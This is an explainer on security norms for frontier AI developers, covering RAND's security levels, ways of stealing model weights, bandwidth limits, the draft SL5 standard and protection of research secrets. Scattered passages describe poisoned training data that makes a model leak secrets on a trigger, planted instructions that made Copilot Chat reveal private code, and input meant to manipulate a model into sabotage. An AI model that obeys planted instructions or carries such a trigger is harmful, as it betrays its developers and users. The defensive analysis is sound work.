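# Security norms for developers of powerful AI and how they could be enforced

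## What has to be protected, and from whom

Security norms for developers of powerful AI are standards of conduct for those who build the most capable AI models. They cover how the models and the research behind them are protected, the order in which people get access to a new model, and the checks that outsiders may carry out. Governments, researchers and developers have all proposed such standards since 2023, and many are still promises that no court can enforce.

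The proposals respond to two worries. A thief who copies a powerful model gets years of expensive work for very little and can use it in ways its developer would have blocked. A developer can also do damage itself by making a model available to the public, or connecting it to the developer's own systems, before anyone knows how the model behaves.

The models to be protected are frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a paper by the American policy research organisation RAND, defines these as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their day. A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains models at or near that level. As the technology advances, older models stop meeting the definition, and one that deserved the tightest protection two years ago may now have free equivalents.

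### From the training run to the public

Training starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer runs text and other data through them on thousands of specialised chips and gradually changes the numbers until the output improves. The resulting numbers are the model weights. They fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model.

Researchers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and test what it can do. Next, the developer's own staff or automated systems use the unreleased model internally. After release, customers usually send requests to the model over the internet through a programming interface (an API), while the weights stay on servers under the developer's control. Some developers also let another organisation run the model on its own premises. Others publish the weights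 for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value after that.

RAND's list of environments that need protection follows the same path: training, research, internal deployment, the public API, and installations on a customer's premises. The first three come before any customer has seen the model. The weights exist as files from the start of training, so they can be stolen before launch. A stolen copy also lacks the filters and monitoring that surround a public service.

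Theft is only one reason to start safeguards early. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for each stage. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are computing environments cut off from other systems. Before and during internal use, it tests alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend) and monitors the model's behaviour closely. After release, it guards against misuse by customers and misbehaviour at scale. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a checkpoint during training, long before release is considered.

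### Four assets and three harms

Weights get the most attention because they are the product of everything else a developer has paid for. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments such models process. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model. RAND also considers weights easier to defend than a developer's other secrets because the files are huge and few people need to read them in full.

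Algorithmic insights are the methods, code and know-how for training and improving a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 RAND report, cites research showing that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while a stolen weight file provides only one model, but the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use the method. People can also take a method out of the building by remembering it.

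An unreleased model is a separate asset to protect because the outside world has had no time to prepare for it. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, "Critical" for cyber capability for the first time (*Path to Astra*). With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already limited its Mythos model to selected partners such as banks and large technology companies, and in June it added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). This is staged access, in which a developer opens a model to wider groups step by step, with a check before each step.

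The remaining asset is dangerous findings, which are research results that would help an attacker even if no model ever left the developer's servers, such as a weakness in widely used encryption. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported in December 2026 that officials and six AI companies felt the need to repeat the government's assessment that the companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

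The harms to these assets differ in who causes them:

- Theft has happened at least once. RAND knows of one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, and perhaps a second; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta and the French company Mistral.
- Tampering means altering a model, its training data or its code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attacker who poisons training data so that the finished model gives away secrets when it meets a certain trigger. Both RAND reports concentrate on secrecy, and they treat tampering only where it bears on that.
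- Premature or uncontrolled use needs no attacker at all. A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell access to the model too soon.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

Whether a system is secure depends on who is attacking it, so RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), a rough measure of the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then defines five security levels (SL) by the class of attack a system at each level should withstand.

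| Attack class | Typical attackers | Resources behind one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing low-priority targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 can likely thwart most of these efforts |
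| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, one year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | SL4 can likely thwart most of these operations |
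| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these operations |

The levels are cumulative, and the budgets grow by a factor of a million from the first row to the last. OC3 combines two dissimilar threats: criminal gangs, and insiders who use their legitimate access to steal, leak or tamper. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. A developer at SL2 has no assurance against its own staff, although RAND ranks insiders among the biggest risks at that level.

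A system that is likely to stop a single attack may still be breached, because attackers can try again. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If a system defeated 95 per cent of them, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Experts also agree less about the lower rows of the table than the upper ones. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 involve. On the higher levels, their views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Its later design study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, proposes purpose-built facilities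 for SL5, with operating constraints that include limited connectivity and fixed software.

Judging the threat from state attackers depends partly on trusting officials. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* cites warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the US National Security Agency, and the cyberspace ambassador Nathaniel Fick that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. If they are right, a count of published cases understates the danger, but outsiders have no good way to tell by how much.

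The scale does not require developers to reach any particular level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend it to algorithmic insights, note that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

### From norm to treaty

The same rule, such as one allowing only staff who need the weights to access them, can be much more or less binding depending on who enforces it.

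A norm is a shared expectation that nobody in particular enforces. A developer that ignores one risks criticism and perhaps the loss of customers or employees. A company that makes a voluntary commitment puts the expectation in writing, so anyone can hold the company to it, but the penalty for breaking it is still embarrassment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing.

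When a contract includes security terms, the other party, such as a government buyer or an insurer, can enforce them by refusing payment, ending the contract or suing for damages. This works only against developers that wanted the deal. A law binds developers whether they agree or not, and regulators, prosecutors and courts can enforce it with fines, orders to stop or, in some legal systems, prison.

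International agreements bind states, and no police force has authority over them all. If one government breaks an agreement, the others can publicise the breach, impose trade restrictions or stop complying themselves. Much therefore depends on verification, which means checking that each party keeps its commitments. Many international texts on AI fall well short of a treaty. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, but had not yet set them.

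Turning a norm into a law requires a working compliance regime, with a body in charge, a set of requirements, and ways to check that developers meet them and to enforce them.

### The commitments from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Under the third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), signatories promised to limit access to "proprietary and unreleased model weights" to people whose jobs require it, run a robust programme for detecting insider threats, and store and handle the weights in a suitably secure environment. The promises on testing and public reporting centred on major public releases.

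The text applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so, read literally, it did not cover a model that only matched that frontier. The White House described the list as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Wang and colleagues later scored all sixteen signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score for weight security was 17 per cent, equivalent to eight passes in 48 yes-or-no checks, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which a company might withhold for good security reasons, and some of the eleven hardly develop models. From public disclosures, outsiders could not tell whether the weights were badly guarded, and the government had set up no mechanism to find out.

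Later steps added detail, and then some checking:

- In 2024 RAND published SL1 to SL5, which gave companies and officials a common scale.
- In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which repeat the 2023 wording on weights. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have done so.
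- In August 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models.
- In June 2026 a US executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, made it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.
- In November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that four outside organisations would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from within.

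In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, though the CBS News headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), also describes its controls as morally binding. In December the signatories agreed to have an external auditor by the end of the month and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of each board meet to review compliance by that January date.

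## Protecting model weights from theft

The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised to keep unreleased weights in a suitably secure environment, but nobody had specified which protections that required. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, recommends a detailed set of protections for each security level. It also lists the ways attackers could steal weights from a company and gives experts' estimates of which attackers could carry out each one.

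### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND counts 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine groups. It included most of them because it found a real case of someone using the method successfully. It also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts knew from unpublished cases.

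| Group | Methods | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | An employee has not installed a security update, and an intruder uses the old flaw to run a program on the employee's computer |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | A caller pretends to be from the IT department and talks an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | The login software has a flaw that lets people in without a valid password |
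| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A researcher leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | An outsider hides malicious code in a machine-learning tool that the developer uses |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | A spy picks up the faint electromagnetic signals that computers give off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | An intruder leaves a doctored USB cable on an employee's desk |
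| Supply chain attacks | 3 | A thief gets in through a supplier that holds some of the company's data |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A foreign agency bribes or blackmails an employee |

The AI-specific group also includes ways to copy or imitate a model by sending it questions through its public service. These attacks don't involve taking the weights file, so protecting the file does little to stop them.

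A thief may need to combine several methods, such as using a stolen password to reach the network and then a software flaw to reach the right server. RAND therefore scored each method separately, from 1 to 5, by how likely a single operation was to succeed at that step. The scores assume the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection. Eight of the 38 methods got the lowest score for every attacker up to criminal syndicates and insiders, but a higher score for state-backed operations. A developer that plans only for criminals can ignore those eight methods and may never have considered them.

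The nine groups are largely separate routes, so a company cannot make up for weakness in one by spending more on another. A company that encrypts its main copy of the weights and posts guards at the data centre could still lose the model through a forgotten duplicate. Some routes are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach at LastPass, a password-storage company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier.

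RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary computer intrusion. Their opinions varied much more on attacks using physical break-ins, supply chains, human spies and emissions from equipment, which few academics study and few attackers can carry out. They agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific methods were, but on little else about them. The scores are rough averages of opinion, most reliable for the attackers that developers already know how to handle.

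### What each security level adds

By SL2, a developer should store weights only on servers, encrypt them, and track every copy on its network. Higher levels build on that inventory, because a developer cannot protect copies it does not know about.

At SL3, the developer reduces the number of places an attacker could target by centralising the weights on dedicated machines and giving fewer people access. Those people work through a restricted software interface that might let them run the model or start a training job but not copy the weights. More than one person must approve sensitive operations. Staff and automated systems watch for unusual activity, and the security team plants decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch. Supply-chain checks cover software, computers and air conditioning. RAND also wants developers to hire an elite outside team, give it access to the system's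 design and code, and have it attack the system and test what a malicious insider could do.

Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's compromise relies on the restricted interface, because researchers who can use a model but cannot read its weights pose less risk.

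SL4 is meant to protect against attackers who may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND therefore recommends that developers rely on hardware instead of software for protection at the most critical points. Under SL4, the machines that hold the weights have fewer ways to communicate, and a physical device limits how much data can leave them per second. The developer bans unauthorised electronics near the equipment and occasionally tests employees' integrity. It also vets its investors, because a hostile shareholder could put pressure on management.

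This level also adds encryption in use. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it, and an intruder who controls the computer can then read it. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a valuable next step for weight security, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

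At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Everyone who enters the room where they are kept works under supervision, and the rules on moving data should stop even approved staff from taking large amounts out. The developer makes critical software and hardware itself or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. Security takes priority over keeping the service running, so an engineer may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

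The number of independent security layers doubles at each level, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose each layer lets through one attack in three. If the layers fail independently, two layers let through about 11 per cent of attacks (1/3 × 1/3), four let through about 1.2 per cent, and eight let through about 0.015 per cent. But independence is hard to achieve. If one administrator can switch off all eight layers, a thief can get past them by recruiting that administrator.

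### How long the weights take to leave

The limit on outgoing data is easier to judge with numbers. Those that follow are illustrative and do not describe any particular company. Take a weights file of 2 terabytes, which is 2 × 10¹² bytes. A byte contains eight bits, so the thief has to move 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time:

time in seconds = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ speed in bits per second

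| Speed of the outgoing connection | Seconds | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 1,600 | about 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 160,000 | about 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 1,600,000 | about 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 16,000,000 | about 185 days |

On the fast connection, the theft could be over before anyone had read the first alert. On the slowest, the thief would have to use the entire connection for six months without being detected, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would reduce the time to about 46 days. Using ten such connections at once would also cut the time to a tenth, so the limit has to apply to their combined traffic.

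A limit on outbound bandwidth has to leave room for legitimate use. A public service that produces a million tokens per second, at four bytes each, needs 32 megabits per second. If the limit were set just high enough for that traffic, a thief who used all of it could remove the weights in about 5.8 days, but customers would lose service and notice within minutes. A thief who used only 1 per cent of the capacity would attract less attention but need about 579 days.

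These figures help explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called the limits extremely useful and said they hardly interfere with normal work, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A model that returns text to a few hundred researchers can operate behind a very tight limit, but a busy public service needs a looser one, and a training run spread over several sites needs to move enormous amounts of data. Output limits also don't stop someone from copying the weights to a disk and walking out with it, so the higher security levels combine them with guards, searches and a ban on personal devices.

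### The SL5 Standard

RAND outlined SL5 and said that parts of it still needed development. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. About 100 people work on the project's technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed to the draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

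The draft adapts a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which many high-security organisations already use. A control is a single requirement, such as having two people authorise an action. The draft's controls fall into ten families:

- access control
- configuration management
- identification and authentication
- physical and environmental protection
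- programme management
- personnel security
- acquisition of systems and services
- supply-chain risk
- protection of systems and communications
- integrity of systems and information

This deliberately covers only part of what SL5 would need. Thiergart and colleagues started with the measures that take years to prepare, because a company cannot add them quickly once a threat becomes urgent.

Rooms that contain protected information need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against electromagnetic leaks, and entrances with two interlocking doors. They have no windows unless safety codes require them. Wireless devices must stay outside, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A company that has already built an ordinary data centre would find much of this difficult to add.

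AI chips take just as long, because a manufacturer has to include security features before it finalises a chip's design. Developers must therefore ask for them years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can block access to their own memory even when an intruder controls the computer around them. But NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on protections in the main processor, and the makers of commercial chips do not promise security against physical attacks. Vetting staff for the most sensitive jobs is the third slow item, and private employers cannot check people as thoroughly as a government can.

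The Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. It chose this timeline with automated AI research in mind. OpenAI has said it expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and Thiergart and colleagues think a model that can speed up AI research would be an exceptionally attractive target for states. Much of such a model's value would come from work inside the company, so a developer could accept running it on an isolated network, which would be hard to do while serving millions of customers.

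The proposed network has no connection to the outside world, although encrypted links can join its sites. It contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where systems can work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Sensitive operations on the weights require two people, at least one of them an employee with the highest internal clearance. Experiments that do not need direct access take place elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments where researchers and AI models can try new code more freely. A physical limit on each enclave's bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if the other defences fail. Data too large to send within this limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

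This design covers development, training and internal use. If a company also served the same weights to the public, it would have to keep another copy outside the isolated network, and attackers would target that copy. This form of SL5 is therefore best suited to models that a developer has decided not to release, or not to release yet.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between enclaves against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They also worry that training data and other outside material might contain text or images that manipulate a model into leaking or sabotaging research. Their draft requires companies to hold such material in a separate area and screen it, but they concede that today's screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

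### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

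Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to an exact score, since an outside assessor may miss protections that a company keeps secret, and can just as easily miss a forgotten copy of the weights or a control that was documented but never put in place. The score also hides differences between systems. RAND defines its levels for individual systems, but as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out, the newspaper's rating applied to the companies. A company could protect its newest model much better than its older ones.

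Anthropic's own account is not much more reassuring. According to Faisal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to get there. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses in public. It also bears on the rating itself, since RAND's SL3 covers insiders as well as criminal gangs, and a company that leaves its most capable insiders out of its plans may meet only half of that definition.

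Despite the similar name, Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" is a company standard with its own list of threats and safeguards, and meeting it does not put a developer at RAND's SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. These estimates may share some sources, but none places a leading company at SL4.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day the company launched its limited release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what seems to be the same episode in more detail. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a model. Their access lasted several weeks and included Mythos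 Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring, and ended the access the same day. Nobody took any weights, so the contractors could use the model only while their access lasted, whereas a thief with the weights could have kept using it indefinitely.

In the other incident, three researchers in India from a small security firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in September with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The work was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Companies run such programmes so that friendly researchers find flaws before criminals do, and RAND recommends them from SL2 upwards. A successful break-in is therefore partly a sign that the programme works. Getting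 into a company's systems also does not mean getting to its weights, which should sit behind further defences.

The size of the team is more troubling, because three people at a small firm are closer to RAND's second class of attacker than to its fourth. RAND's experts scored the 38 methods in 2024 based on what attackers could do at the time, and the researchers warned that some scores might change substantially. If an AI model can do work that once required a larger team, attackers with modest budgets can move into a higher class. A developer would then need better defences to stay at the same security level.

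### The cost in speed

Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply-chain controls and restricting what employees can reach. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. RAND also expected a slowdown, saying that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels. Its experts argued most about the measures with the largest effect on collaboration and company culture.

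Under the SL5 draft, all code would need testing and a signature before it runs inside a weight enclave. Researchers there could not work as they often do now, trying something, looking at the result and changing the code a minute later. Companies might also have to give up training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that sites could work separately and exchange their updates once a day on physical disks.

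Defenders of stricter security suggest practical ways to limit its burden. Restricted interfaces let many people use a model even if very few can read its weights. The SL5 design applies its strictest rules only inside the enclaves and allows quick experiments outside them. A company can also prepare its buildings and chips now and put off the daily restrictions until it has a model that justifies them. Preparation still costs money, and a company that has paid for secure buildings may keep finding reasons to delay the restrictions.

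The remaining cost is uncertain, since RAND's experts gave very different estimates and no frontier developer has yet worked under SL5 rules. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could spend more in any case. She sees a mismatch between their warnings about AI and their spending on cybersecurity, and told the Financial Times that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

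### Whether any defence can stop a determined state

Some security experts doubt that these measures would keep out a leading intelligence service, and past breaches support their view. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches includes several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. One of the 38 attack methods RAND describes is crossing into a network with no outside connection. Once a state has paid to develop a tool, using it against one more target costs very little, so a company that estimates its safety from the market price of such tools will overestimate it. RAND believes that nobody can currently use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state.

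The intermediate levels are still useful. A developer at SL4 would probably stop most of a leading state's standard operations, so the state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to get the weights and pass up another target. Delay also helps, because a thief who needs an extra year may end up with an outdated model. A slow theft also gives the developer more chances to notice it and cut the connection.

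RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies, and Rosen wants companies to have access to classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Most of RAND's analysis concerns secret theft by a foreign state, but its list of physical attacks also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. Passwords and bandwidth limits offer little protection against a government that can send soldiers to the data centre. RAND also warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil.

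Doubt about whether companies can stop states is a good reason not to promise complete protection, but a weaker reason to stay near SL3, because RAND does not expect SL3 to stop even a state's routine operations. If the experts who had more faith in SL3 are right, companies that go further are wasting money. Published cases cannot resolve this disagreement, since most state operations never become public. Anthropic, which knows its own defences, has not claimed that they would stop a state.

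### Passing a list and being secure

A company can carry out every measure on a list and still lose its weights, because it configured one of them badly or because the thief used a method the list does not cover. RAND warns that a very prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organisation's particular needs, and it describes its own benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They set out what experts in 2024 considered the minimum for each level. The levels depend on which attackers a system can stop, and no checklist can establish that directly.

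Leaving each company to set its own requirements has drawbacks too. General cybersecurity frameworks have moved in that direction, and RAND accepts that this may suit companies that mainly risk their own money. But when a theft could harm the public, officials need to compare developers, which they cannot do if each company defines robust security differently. A shared list of requirements also makes omissions easier to see. If a developer has no limit on outgoing data, someone can ask why, though the developer may have a good reason.

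Testing can help developers find out whether the listed measures actually protect the weights. At SL4, RAND wants developers to try to steal their own weights, both with automated tools and by hand. Thiergart and colleagues would have companies test a sample of new AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the chips block outside access to their memory and reject unsigned code. Such tests can prove that a defence fails, but a failed attempt at theft is weaker evidence that the defence works, because it covers only the methods the testers tried, and a hostile state may know others.

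Testers also need access to a developer's internal systems. Anthropic complained that RAND had not seen its internal systems for the December assessments, and the company could address this by letting qualified outsiders attempt a theft under controlled conditions. It would have to trust them with detailed knowledge of its defences, which a thief would also want.

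## Protecting research secrets and dangerous findings

A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a weights file by months, but it gives almost no protection to a research method. A 5,000-word description of a training technique is about 30 kilobytes, or 240,000 bits. A connection limited to 1 megabit per second would send it in about a quarter of a second. A program of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes per line, would take 16 seconds. An employee could also remember the technique and describe it to someone outside without using the connection.

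### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count ways of running a finished model more cheaply as algorithmic insights, but not raw data or general knowledge that is already public. An insight is harder to protect if it is simple, if many employees need it, if it exists in several forms, or if outsiders can work it out from the product. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so if a company secures only the code, a thief could still get the recipe from the document or from those people.

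Some of the most valuable insights are among the easiest to pass on. The attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another, is central to the transformer design behind most language models. Participants in RAND's workshop said an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Competitors can also learn about a method from a product that uses it. When the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, went on sale, competitors could see that the approach worked and try to reproduce it.

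Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack methods, 38 of them taken from RAND's work on model weights. One of the six additions is poisoning training data. The other five involve people: watching a workplace from outside, planting a device inside, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees, and elicitation, which means drawing out secrets in an apparently innocent conversation. AI conferences are well suited to elicitation because researchers there expect technical questions from strangers and may not know which details their employers consider secret.

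RAND based its ratings on the judgement of 20 specialists it consulted in 2025. Three were experts in attacks through human sources, and only one was an expert in AI research. The group was well qualified to judge how secrets leak, but less qualified to judge how much the remedies would hinder research.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. To protect its insights, a developer first needs suitable protection for its weights, because they can reveal its methods, and then adds further measures.

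| Level | Main technical and physical additions | What changes for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions; private copies of AI tools for internal tests | Very little |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, secure communication channels, access according to job role | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels, divided networks, software that blocks suspicious transfers | No personal devices or removable storage; controls on screenshots and copied text |
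| ISL4 | Isolated networks, encryption between research areas, shielded and soundproofed rooms | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; remote work only from approved fixed locations |
| ISL5 | Hardened facilities cut off from outside networks; separate suppliers for separate research areas | All work at approved sites, travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site |

The first two levels are mostly good practice that many developers may already follow. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare ISL3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do, so companies can evidently work that way. ISL4 and ISL5 would change daily research far more, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

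Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered the shielded rooms essential for protection against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Supporters of the strictest rules generally accepted that the rules were costly and disruptive, and opponents accepted that the security need was real. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

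AI coding assistants can undermine these divisions. An assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may suggest a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers could plant instructions that made GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and access keys from private projects. ISL4 bans assistants that run outside the company's own systems, but an internal assistant with too much access could still leak secrets between teams.

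### From job application to last day

RAND adds screening of new employees at ISL3. At ISL5, people who handle certain insights need a government clearance or an equivalent check. Screening can expose a false identity, but it may miss an agent a state has spent years training to be an excellent candidate.

Employees should see only the secrets their jobs require. At ISL2 this need-to-know rule is an informal habit. At ISL3 the company formalizes it by dividing secret research into compartments. For each compartment, it records the contents, assigns a codename and lists the people allowed in. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to the compartment, the login system keeps everyone else out, and software monitors for information passing between compartments. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, so even an administrator in one cannot read files in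 another.

If 200 researchers all know the four secret parts of a training recipe, a foreign agency needs to recruit only one of them. If instead 50 researchers know each part and nobody knows two, the agency needs at least four recruits. RAND requires that kind of separation for the top compartments at ISL5, but it makes work harder for AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

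Monitoring continues throughout employment. At ISL3, software flags departures from each person's normal use of the company's systems, and managers carry out spot checks. ISL4 adds canary traps, in which the company plants false details in documents so that it can trace a leak to its source. Employees must report certain relationships and submit publications for review. They must also take holidays, because a colleague who covers for them may notice something wrong.

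Procedures for departing employees begin at ISL2. A company can close their accounts, collect their laptops and remind them of their legal duties, but they still remember what they learned and may not realise that some of it is secret. A nondisclosure agreement lets the company sue over a breach, but only if it finds out about it.

### An engineer at Google and a recorder at OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then started another while still working for Google. He told investors he could adapt Google's designs to build an AI supercomputer. He moved the files onto his own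 computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

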